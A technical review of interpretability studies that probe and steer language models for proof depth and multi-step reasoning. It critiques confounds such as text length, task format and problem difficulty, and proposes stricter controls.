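To test whether the graph influences the model's answers, Zhong and colleagues edited hidden states in Qwen3-4B. They stopped the model after 384 tokens of reasoning and found the tokens where it mentioned statements from the correct proof. They then moved the layer-21 states at those tokens one step, limited in size, in a direction calculated to bring the three probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. The model then continued from the edited states.

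They tested this on problems the model had originally failed. Without steering, 47 of 363 continuations (13%) reached the correct answer. One intervention raised this to 63 (17%), and further interventions after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens raised it to 73 (20%).

If we treat the continuations as independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 47 and 63 about one time in ten, and one as large as that between 47 and 73 about one time in a hundred. The result for repeated steering is therefore unlikely to be noise, but it could arise in several ways without the model using depth.

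Zhong and colleagues compare steering only with no steering, and report no edits of equal size in random directions. Disturbing the model might be enough to improve its results on this sample, because ProofWriter's questions have true-or-false answers and a model that abandons a wrong answer is likely to give the right one. Applying the same edits to problems the model originally got right would show how often they turn right answers into wrong ones.

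The edits also reveal part of the solution, because they affect only tokens that mention statements from the correct proof. Even a meaningless change to those tokens could draw the model's attention to those statements, so a random-direction control would need to use the same tokens. A more informative control would steer those tokens towards a graph with the depths reversed. If the model uses depth, this should improve performance less than steering towards the correct graph, and might reduce it.

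Even a successful control of this kind wouldn't isolate depth unless the researchers separated the probes, because the edits combine the three probes' losses with equal weight. A gain could come entirely from the adjacency probe.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, designed a sharper test for syntax. They had BERT fill in the masked word in ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling". "Was" fits if only the dog is falling, and "were" fits if the boy is falling too. They edited BERT's hidden states until a structural probe predicted one parse or the other, then checked whether BERT's choice of verb changed to match.

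The results suggested that the version of BERT trained to fill in missing words uses the syntax that the probes read. There was no such evidence for a version trained to answer questions, although probes decoded syntax well from it too. Tucker and colleagues avoid one weakness of steering towards a correct answer, because both parses are valid and each predicts a specific change in the output.

The enlarged Fiona theory allows a similar test for proof depth, because "Fiona is red" has node depth 1 in the two-step proof that she is nice and 4 in the five-step proof. Researchers could edit the hidden states at mentions of this fact towards either depth, using edits of equal size, and record which proof the model writes. Both proofs reach the same answer, so the edits couldn't affect the choice of proof by revealing the answer. If the model uses depth to organise its reasoning, steering towards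 4 should make it more likely to derive that Fiona is young and smart before it concludes that she is nice.

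## Transformers trained on Horn clauses with surface cues balanced out

Zhong and colleagues could not control which shortcuts Qwen3 learned in training. Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch can choose its training problems, so they can remove cues that would let it answer without deduction. Two studies did this with Horn clauses, which are rules with one conclusion, any number of conditions and no negation. All statements in a problem concern the same individual, so a theory only determines which properties, or predicates, that individual has.

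### Two generators for the same problems

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT on problems about someone called Alice. Each problem has 5 to 30 predicates, up to four times as many rules, and a depth of at most 6.

They first showed that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand. The first layer parses the text, and every later layer does one round of forward chaining. Attention copies the truth value of each predicate to the rules that have it as a condition. If a rule's three conditions receive the values $a$, $b$ and $c$, the MLP sets its conclusion to

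$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.4)].$$

A true condition has a value of at least 0.8 and a false one has a value of at most 0.2, so the result is 1 if all three conditions are true and 0 otherwise. With 12 layers, this network solves every problem up to depth 10. Its last layer records which predicates are true, but not the round in which each became true. A transformer can therefore solve all these problems without storing proof depth.

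Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT can learn deduction from examples, which they generated in two ways. The rule-priority generator picks facts, rules and a query at random, then works out the answer by forward chaining. The label-priority generator first assigns each predicate a random truth value, then picks facts and rules consistent with those values. Both can produce any problem in the space, so a model that had learned deduction from one should also do well on the other.

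| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

After training on a mixture of both kinds of problem, BERT scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of the label-priority problems with more alternative proofs.

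Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That seems right for the label-priority model, which scores only 66.9% on rule-priority problems of depth 1. But the rule-priority model scores above 99% on both kinds of problem up to depth 2, so it may deduce for a couple of steps and rely on cues after that.

### Cues that come with the problems

Rule count is the simplest cue, because extra rules can only make more predicates provable. About half of the queries are provable in rule-priority problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in those with 80. Queries are less likely to be provable when the average number of conditions per rule is higher, since rules with more conditions are harder to apply. Both statistics also predict the answer when the researchers sample problems uniformly from the whole space, which supports their claim that such cues are inherent in reasoning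 problems rather than caused by a poorly designed generator. The exact relation between cue and answer varies between generators, which would explain why a model that relies on it fails to transfer.

To test this, they discarded problems until rule count no longer predicted the answer, for theories of up to 80 rules. A BERT trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% on label-priority problems of depth 6, up from 57.3%. The original BERT lost 7.2 points at depth 6 on balanced problems, and they argue that only its use of rule count can explain the loss. This overstates the result a little, because the BERT trained on balanced problems also did 2.6 points worse on them than on unbalanced ones, so the balanced problems seem to be harder in themselves.

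To balance this one cue, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems as they kept, and the amount of data needed grows quickly with more cues. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the queries are provable, so balancing them takes at least 5.5 times the data. If the average rule length is also held within a narrow range, 97.5% are provable and the data needed rises to 20 times. Fixing the rule count at 58 as well raises these figures to 99.1% and 55.6 times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all the cues this way.

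### Rebalancing depth

Vompa and Tammet edit problems as well as discarding them. Their standard model uses the Llama 3 architecture with only eight layers and about 2.2 million parameters. Its input is symbolic, with one token per predicate and tags that mark each token as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query. They train it on rule-priority problems with up to 30 predicates and a depth of up to 6, then test it on both kinds of problem with up to 60 predicates and a depth of up to 12.

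Unlike BERT, the model learns for every problem both to answer directly and to write out the forward-chaining proof, and a mask stops the direct answer from attending to the written proof. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) had already added proof steps to Zhang and colleagues' problems so that a model could learn which rule to apply next. In Vompa and Tammet's experiments, training on the written proofs raised the accuracy of the direct answers from 65.6% to 85.7% on label-priority problems within the training range.

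Vompa and Tammet label each unprovable query with the last round of forward chaining that derives anything new, because balancing these queries by backward depth had let a model guess the answer from how soon forward chaining stopped. They generate 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and answer, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, unlike in RuleTaker.

Part of the cue remains because forward chaining will still tend to run for more rounds when the query is provable. If a query has depth 3, forward chaining in its theory ends at round 3 when the query is unprovable, but may go on to derive other predicates in rounds 4 and 5 when it is provable.

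### Near-identical problems with opposite answers

To balance the other cues, Vompa and Tammet turn each problem into a close copy with the opposite answer. Suppose a theory states that Bob is big and has these rules:

- Big people are rough.
- Rough people are green.
- Kind people are cold.

"Bob is green" is provable. If we replace the second rule with "Cold people are green", the statement is no longer provable, but the theory still has the same number of facts and rules, and the same number of rules that conclude someone is green.

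Their program makes such swaps automatically. To break a proof in a rule-priority problem, it removes rules or facts one at a time until the query is unprovable. It usually replaces each removed rule with another that has the same conclusion but different conditions. To make a query provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof at the intended depth and removes an existing rule with the same conclusion.

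If every problem had a copy with identical counts and the opposite answer, no count would correlate with the answer at all. The real copies come close:

| Rule-priority problems: correlation with provability | Original | Edited copies | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the query predicate | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
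| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

Their argument for why this discourages shortcuts is short. Let $\phi$ be the vector of counts for a problem, and let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between the two problems in a pair. A linear classifier with weights $w$ that separates their scores by a margin $\epsilon$ needs

$$\|w\| \ge \frac{\epsilon}{\|\Delta\phi\|}.$$

If the counts differ by only 0.1, a margin of 1 requires weights of size 10 or more, which weight decay penalises. The argument doesn't cover nonlinear shortcuts. As Vompa and Tammet point out, a transformer might learn to tell originals from edited copies and then apply the original correlation to the originals.

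A basic version of the model that learned only direct answers scored 87.9% on rule-priority problems. Adding the edited copies to its training data lowered its score to 55.7%, close to guessing. Vompa and Tammet argue that the score fell because a model that depends on shortcuts such as these cues has nothing left to learn from once they are gone. But when the model also learned from written proofs, adding the copies raised average accuracy on label-priority problems from 76.9% to 85.1%, with the number of training examples held equal.

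### The same idea for depth

All of these correlations are with provability, so balancing them does not stop the same quantities from predicting depth. For example, if problems of depth 1 had 10 rules, problems of depth 2 had 20, and so on, whatever the answer, rule count would correlate perfectly with depth despite having no correlation with provability. A depth probe on Vompa and Tammet's models would therefore need its own controls for length.

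The corresponding pair for depth would keep the counts and the answer the same and change only the number of steps:

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Bob is big. Bob is kind. | Bob is big. Bob is kind. |
| Rules | Big people are rough. Rough people are green. Green people are young. Kind people are cold. | Big people are young. Kind people are rough. Rough people are green. Green people are cold. |
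| Depth of "Bob is young" | 3 | 1 |
| Depth of "Bob is cold" | 1 | 3 |

Each word appears as a fact, a condition and a conclusion the same number of times in one theory as in the other. Forward chaining derives the same four conclusions from both theories in three rounds. Each theory has one query at depth 1 and one at depth 3, and each query is at depth 1 in one theory and depth 3 in the other. A probe that uses only the theory, only the query or only these counts will therefore be right half the time.

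This example still has one shortcut, because a single rule links a fact directly to the query at depth 1 but not at depth 3. A model could detect that link without following the longer chain. Pairs with depths of 3 and 4 would avoid the shortcut.

### Reading provability at every token

Vompa and Tammet used a variant of the logit lens to study which predicates the model treats as proved, rather than probing for depth. A language model makes its prediction by multiplying its last hidden state by an output matrix, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers.

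As Barez and colleagues point out, this assumes that earlier hidden states are already in a format the output matrix can decode, but often they aren't. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best" to "worst" when it completes a familiar phrase. The steps are readable only in layers 9 to 11 with the plain lens, but from layer 3 with a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer.

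Vompa and Tammet's correction is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. They take the hidden states $H_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ and look for the matrix that brings them as close as possible to the final states $H_L$:

$$R_\ell = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|H_\ell R - H_L\|_F$$

A rotation preserves lengths and distances, so it can't amplify faint information as a general linear map could. The rotated state is then normalised, and the model's own output weights for "provable" and "unprovable" are applied to it.

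They call this probe training-free because it needs no labels, but they do fit the rotation to final states that encode the model's answers. For hidden states of 256 numbers, the rotation has 32,640 free values. If an early layer contains only a cue that correlates with provability, the best rotation may align that cue with the answer. Scoring the readout on pairs of near-identical problems would guard against this, because both problems in a pair have nearly the same cues.

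They apply the readout to every token of the problem and compare the results with those of a logic solver. On label-priority problems up to depth 6, the F1 score rises as they add layers, so the status of intermediate predicates becomes easier to read across the whole problem. They also break the score down by the number of predicates. Accuracy on the direct answers rises with layer count too, though larger and deeper problems remain harder:

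| Layers | Depth 0–6, up to 30 predicates | Depth 0–6, up to 60 | Depth 7–12, up to 30 | Depth 7–12, up to 60 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 85.7% | 80.9% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 92.2% | 60.3% | 53.7% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 81.8% | 71.9% |
| 128 | 100% | 98.9% | 93.2% | 78.0% |

Training does not directly push the model to store the answers in this form, because the loss covers only its outputs. The output weights for "provable" are trained only on the query, yet they also indicate the status of other predicates, at tokens where the model never has to answer. This is hard to explain by a probe memorising its labels.

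### Intermediate conclusions compared with a depth number

Decoding intermediate conclusions is better evidence of inference than decoding a single depth number, mainly because a confound is much less likely to explain success. Depth takes one of seven values here, and anything that grows with the length of the problem will predict it fairly well. Decoding the status of 30 predicates requires 30 yes-or-no answers, and problem length can't distinguish the true predicates from the false ones because it is the same for all 30.

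A forward-chaining model also needs the pattern, but not the depth number. And we can test the readout. If rules lead from "big" to "rough" to "green", then "rough" should become readable no later than "green", and if we delete the first rule, both should stay unproved.

An F1 score over all tokens can still mislead because it mixes easy predicates with informative ones. Some predicates are tagged as facts in the input, so the readout can get them right without any deduction. Others appear in no fact and no rule's conclusion, so they are obviously unprovable. The informative predicates are those that follow from rules and those that appear only as conclusions of rules whose conditions fail.

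Cues that belong to a whole theory can also raise a score pooled across theories. Before balancing, the ratio of rules to facts correlates with provability at 0.437 in label-priority problems. A readout that called most predicates provable in some theories and few in others could score well without distinguishing the predicates within any theory. The concern is greater because every token of the problem can attend to the query, so a token might encode whether the query is provable instead of whether its own predicate is. Scoring each theory separately would remove both problems. The number of rules that conclude the query, a cue from individual predicates, correlates with provability more weakly in these tests, at only 0.090.

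It is unclear how far the result extends beyond these models, which were trained to write the same intermediate conclusions in their proofs. Vompa and Tammet also tested open language models with about 30 billion parameters. On label-priority problems, direct answers were no better than guessing from depth 2 onwards, although Qwen3 stayed above 90% when it could write out its steps. This is in tension with Zhong and colleagues' main result, in which probes ordered statements with depths of up to 5 using Qwen3's activations from before it had written any reasoning. ProofWriter's English theories may be easier than the label-priority problems. Measuring Qwen3's direct answers on those theories would show how many steps it can complete in a single pass.

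### Steps and layers don't always line up

A model may have made an inference even if the intermediate conclusion is missing. Vompa and Tammet tracked the readout at the query token through their eight-layer model. When every rule had one condition, the readout settled on the right answer for at least three quarters of the queries at depth $d$ by about layer $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$, which is layer 3 for depth 6. When every rule had three conditions, it settled only around layer $d$.

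The slower pattern fits forward chaining. The faster one fits a model that merges neighbouring rules and can therefore skip intermediate conclusions, as in the ProofWriter example about Erin. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a similar shortcut in graph search, where the hidden state for each point holds the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges two such sets, so a set can double in size with every layer.

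Vompa and Tammet suggest that their model uses a mixture of merging and forward chaining. This would explain why intermediate conclusions are readable at all, and it is one possible explanation for the delay. Another is that the model uses some of the extra layers to collect the conditions. Problems with three conditions per rule are also harder for the model, which scores 81% on them at depth 6, compared with 95% on problems with one.

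Even when proof depth is fixed, the type of problem affects how early the answer settles. Another version of the model runs a single layer eight times. On rule-priority problems of depth 6, the kind it was trained on, the answer settled in fewer than six passes. On label-priority problems of the same depth, it took at least six. Vompa and Tammet interpret the early answers as a sign of shortcuts. Whether or not they are right, the layer at which an answer becomes readable is not a direct measure of proof depth.

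In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) tested what each layer contributes, not only what can be read out from it. Their six-layer model receives the links of a tree, a root and a goal, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. They proposed that the model starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. If so, a layer's attention output should depend only on which node lies that many levels above the goal, and the output from a different tree with the same node there should work in its place. Such swaps preserved nearly all of the model's performance on paths of up to five links.

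For longer paths, they suspected that the model builds pieces of the path at otherwise unneeded tokens and joins them later. A linear probe recovered these pieces with an F1 of about 93%. They then replaced the hidden states at those tokens with states from other trees. The replacement had no effect on paths of up to four links, little effect at five, and a large effect on longer paths, where the model should need the pieces. The same test would suit Vompa and Tammet's models. If changing the state for "rough" from proved to unproved also changed the answer for "green", we would know that the model uses the conclusion that the probe decodes.

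### Layer-by-layer readouts on family relations

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether ordinary pretrained models need more layers for longer chains of inference. They used short family stories with 2 to 10 relations, or hops. In one five-hop story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. The model has to complete "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with "grandson".

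With the plain logit lens applied to the last token, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. In four of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

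This is weaker evidence of step-by-step inference than Vompa and Tammet's, because the lens decodes only the final answer. The stories contain no distractors, so every hop also adds a sentence, and the later rise could be due to story length. Hop count also overstates the inference needed. Jim is already Kenneth's grandson after three hops, and the two brothers don't change the answer.

The plain lens also reveals little about the first two thirds of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top predictions in early layers come mostly from the tens of thousands of less common tokens, as we would expect if they were close to arbitrary. Curth and colleagues chose it over a tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each layer is to outputting the answer, which can differ from whether the model has already worked it out. A model can also be closer to outputting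 the answer in its middle layers than at the end. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories in its middle layers and fell to 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank to fill in.

Their causal experiments give more evidence about intermediate steps. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In pretrained models, longer stories generally led information about the changed word to move to later tokens at earlier layers. In GPT-2 and Pythia models that they had fine-tuned on the task, information about earlier relations also passed through the later family words on its way to the answer, before the model reached the question.

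That is what we would expect if these models combine relations as they read, but they could also be keeping the relations separate and combining them at the end. Decoding the relation to Kenneth at each step would help decide between these. In the first case, the lens, or a probe trained to do this, should find "son" once the model has read about Gregory and "grandson" once it has read about Jim. Adding distractor sentences about other relatives would ensure that story length alone doesn't reveal the answer.

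## Probes that read format, position or problem identity instead of reasoning

Text length is one of several cues that a probe can pick up instead of reasoning. Three 2026 studies tested for others: the format of a question, a token's position in the model's written reasoning, and which problem the model is working on. None decodes proof depth, but researchers could adapt the controls from all three to depth.

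### When the label is also the dataset

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 represented deduction, ARC-Challenge represented induction, and αNLI represented abduction (choosing the best explanation for an observation). They trained a linear classifier to predict the type of reasoning from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and it was 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40.

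The classifier could have learned to recognise the benchmarks, because LogiQA questions come with a passage and four options, ARC questions are about science, and αNLI questions have only two options. To check, Sahoo and colleagues used residualisation. They fitted a regression that predicts each hidden state from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder:

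$$\tilde h = h - \hat h(\text{source},\ \text{options},\ \text{length})$$

Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

But accuracy had to fall to about chance, whatever Qwen3 encodes. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so each source corresponds to exactly one label. Suppose Qwen3 had a neuron that was 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise. It would be 1 on every LogiQA question and 0 on all the others, so the regression would predict it perfectly from the source and leave a residual of 0 on every question.

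The same is true of any linear signal. An ordinary regression that includes the source leaves residuals that average zero within each benchmark, and therefore within each label. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of questions with label $k$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 if question $i$ has that label and 0 otherwise. When all the classifier's weights are zero, the slope of its training loss is

$$\sum_i (\pi_k - y_{ik})\,\tilde h_i = \pi_k \sum_i \tilde h_i - \sum_{i:\,y_{ik}=1} \tilde h_i = 0,$$

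because both sums are zero. The loss has no other low points, so the best classifier ignores the hidden states. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and they scored the probe by cross-validation. These choices complicate the details, but we should still expect a score near chance.

The experiment therefore shows that this dataset can't distinguish a probe for reasoning from a probe for format, but Qwen3 may still have a signal for the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would leave differences in topic and vocabulary, and their probe could already separate LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly even though both have four options. Their other suggestion, comparing subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA, is better because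 the format would stay the same while the label changed.

Two of their supporting results are also weaker than they seem. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is the score for guessing, though they take it as partial separation. Only αNLI questions have two options, so the classifier should be able to score about 67%. They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. They call this near random, but with several hundred questions it is about five standard errors above 33.3%, so the written reasoning did differ somewhat between benchmarks.

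### Regressing length out of depth

Residualising on length has the same problem when length nearly determines depth. In the Prolog benchmark by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, length and depth correlate at 0.97. If a model had a feature exactly equal to depth, regressing out length would remove 94% of that feature's variance. Giving every token count its own coefficient would remove even more. If no two theories had the same number of tokens, the regression would fit every hidden state perfectly and leave nothing to probe.

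A weaker correlation causes a different problem. In the invented dataset from earlier, the rule count is $n = d + k$, where the depth $d$ and the number of distractors $k$ are independent. If a feature equals depth exactly, regressing out the rule count leaves

$$d - (0.5 + 0.5n) = \frac{d - k - 1}{2}.$$

This is no longer depth but a measure of how far depth exceeds the distractor count, and its correlation with depth is only 0.71. Now suppose the feature equals the distractor count instead, and so contains no information about depth. The regression leaves

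$$k - (0.5n - 0.5) = -\frac{d - k - 1}{2},$$

which is the same quantity with the opposite sign. A linear probe would predict depth equally well from either residual. Residualisation has weakened a feature that encoded depth and added depth to one that didn't, because the rule count that it subtracts itself contains depth. Success on the residuals therefore shows only that the hidden states and the rule count together contain information about depth, as in conditional probing.

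Residualisation can also fail to remove all of the effect of length, because a linear regression on token count removes only a linear relation. A feature that rises with the square of the length would partly remain. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which studies how hidden states change during generation on easy and hard problems, recommends reporting both raw and length-corrected results and checking whether the corrected ones still depend on length.

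Brain researchers have used similar procedures. *Family lexicon*, a study that predicts brain activity from language models, controlled for the length of the names of people and places. It fitted the regression on the training data only, so that test data could not influence the correction, then used the residuals for both training and testing. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compared regression with balancing the sample. For each method, it tested how well brain scans predicted drinking, how well they predicted sex and recruitment site, and how well sex and site predicted drinking. The equivalent for proof depth would be to predict both depth and length from the hidden states, and depth from length, each before and after the correction.

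None of these checks can separate proof depth from input length unless depth varies among examples of the same length, as it does among queries about one theory.

### Twenty random directions

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the geometry they had found affects the model's answers. They calculated the direction from the average hidden state for one type of reasoning to the average for another, and added it to Qwen3's layer-32 states while the model worked on questions it had previously answered wrongly. With this change, it answered 40.0% of them correctly.

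On its own, this looks like a substantial effect. But they repeated the experiment with 20 random directions of the same length, and these produced correct answers 31.7% of the time on average. Much of the gain apparently came from disturbing the model at all, which gave it another chance at questions with only two or four options. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, so

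$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} = 0.286.$$

The result is too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The test used at most 15 questions. If it used 15, the targeted direction got six right and the random directions averaged 4.75. Even if the targeted direction had beaten all 20 random directions, $p$ would have been 1/21, or 0.048. A stronger test would need more questions and random directions.

Random directions are also a fairly weak baseline. Hidden states in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 dimensions but vary much more along some directions than others. A random direction may mostly point where hidden states vary little, so it might affect the output less than the difference between two average hidden states would. A stricter control would shuffle the labels and recalculate the direction in the same way. For proof depth, researchers could train a second probe on depths shuffled among queries about the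 same theory, then steer along its direction at the same tokens and by the same amount.

### Position in written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has a better-designed control for a different confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run where the model was prompted to answer immediately. They called a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They used probes to predict this label on 25 tasks, for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

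The position control that shuffles labels among states at the same position is stricter than the one that gives each position a fixed random label. The real probes beat the stricter control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

The shuffled-label probes scored only 0.552 and 0.532, so position was a weak predictor here and can't explain the main result. The result was consistent across all 50 probes, but the size of the difference varied a lot. For Qwen, it was 0.401 on a task about geometric shapes and 0.042 on one about causal judgement. The causal-judgement probe scored only 0.524, close to chance, and its control scored slightly below chance.

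This control doesn't rule out that the probe is reading the identity of the question, because the shuffling moves labels between questions. Some questions have many recovering states, while 350 of the 9,120 have none in LLaMA. A probe that recognised hard questions could beat the control even if it couldn't tell apart any two states from the same question. Testing on new questions doesn't prevent this if hard questions have features in common. Mehrafarin and Konstas generated one chain of reasoning per question and model, so each question has only one state at each position for a given model. They would need several chains per question to hold both question and position constant.

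Their intervention compares states from the same question. For each question, they averaged the recovering states and the failed states separately, then rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt towards one average or the other. In LLaMA, accuracy rose from 46% to 80% with the recovering average and fell to 9% with the failed one. Both averages come from the same chain, so question difficulty can't explain the difference, and the failed average is a stricter comparison than a random direction. But they selected the recovering states because those states led to the right answer, so the average may simply contain that answer. When they built one direction for a whole task by averaging over its questions, accuracy stayed at 46%.

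A position control for proof depth would shuffle depth labels among steps at the same position in different written proofs. For unbranched proofs written in order, shuffling would change nothing, because the third step, for example, always has depth 3. Position and depth would coincide, as source and label did in Sahoo and colleagues' dataset.

Branching proofs separate a step's depth from its position. Suppose Bob is big and round, big people are rough, round people are quiet, and people who are both rough and quiet are kind. A written proof might derive "rough", "quiet" and "kind" in that order. The third step has depth 2, whereas the third step of an unbranched proof has depth 3. With enough proofs of both kinds, a probe that uses only position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

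### The problem or the attempt

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) examined probes that predict from a model's first few tokens whether it will solve a problem. Published probes of this kind have reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. A high score could mean that the hidden states encode how the attempt is going, or only how hard the problem is.

A small example shows how far difficulty alone can go. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten attempts at a hard problem and gets one right. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy problem a higher score than every attempt at the hard one knows nothing about individual attempts. AUROC compares each correct attempt with each wrong one:

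| Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | Right order |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | Wrong order |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | Tie |

With ties counted as half correct, the AUROC is 0.90. Among attempts at the same problem it is exactly 0.5. Bulut writes the general relation as

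$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. Many studies collect one attempt per problem, which makes $\lambda$ zero. The pooled score then only measures how well the probe compares different problems.

Bulut tested how well problem difficulty predicts success, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. He scored each attempt by the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This score used neither the problem's text nor the model's reasoning on that attempt, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873, well inside the published range for probes.

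Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that had scored 0.84, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 solutions each from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. After four generated tokens, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.849 pooled across problems. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was also indistinguishable from chance at the nine later points Bulut tested, up to 512 tokens.

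The within-problem test used 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare. These problems account for 94% of all failures. The hidden states came from a compressed version of the model, whose top prediction matched the recorded token about 91% of the time. Compression is unlikely to have removed the within-problem signal while leaving the pooled score intact, but it might have removed a small signal.

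A more serious objection is that a probe trained on all problems together may learn difficulty and overlook weaker information about individual attempts. Bulut tested this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes any fixed difference between problems. The new probe scored 0.490 after four tokens and peaked at 0.556 after 32. After four tokens, probes trained separately on each of the 22 problems predicted failure well for only three. In two of those, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning. The hidden states therefore contain some information about individual attempts, but it is small on average and explains almost none of the pooled probe's score.

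The pooled score also fell quickly during generation, from 0.849 after four tokens to about 0.55 after 32. According to Bulut, this is because the last token's state initially contains information about the prompt, which fades as the model writes. If a probe for proof depth also worked best just after the query and got worse as the proof began, it might be responding to features of the question.

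Because proof depth is fixed for each query, while success can vary between attempts, the equivalent comparison for depth is between different queries about the same theory. This comparison needs its own score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 theories, each with one query at every depth from 0 to 5. Only one in 1,000 pairs of queries with different depths comes from the same theory, so a probe could have an excellent pooled score even if it ordered queries within a theory no better than chance.

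Bulut's test applies more directly to Zhong and colleagues' work on generated reasoning. The proof graph became easier to reconstruct mainly on problems that Qwen3-14B went on to solve, but those problems may have had simpler proofs or clearer surface cues. Sampling many answers to each problem would show whether reconstruction also improves more in successful attempts than in failed ones at the same problem.

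### Probes for difficulty

Other studies use difficulty as the probe's target. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard people find mathematics and programming problems. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the best probe's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell report no control for problem length.

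The weakest models also did well. One with half a billion parameters reached 0.82 on the same competition problems, although it would solve few of the hard ones. Hidden states can evidently contain a good estimate of difficulty without containing a solution. Similarly, a model might estimate from surface features of a theory and query that the proof will be long, without having found it.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, did control for length. They trained similar probes on mathematics problems that people had rated for difficulty. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related after removing what other quantities predict about both. They controlled for prompt length, topic and entropy, which here measures the model's uncertainty about its first token:

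| Model | Entropy | Token count | Probe | Probe, with controls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.599 | 0.002 | 0.846 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.387 | 0.246 | 0.866 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.175 | 0.101 | 0.820 | 0.291 |

The first three columns give each quantity's ordinary correlation with difficulty. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the values in the last column are still positive, but the drop from the ordinary correlations is more striking. For Qwen2.5, the correlation almost disappears.

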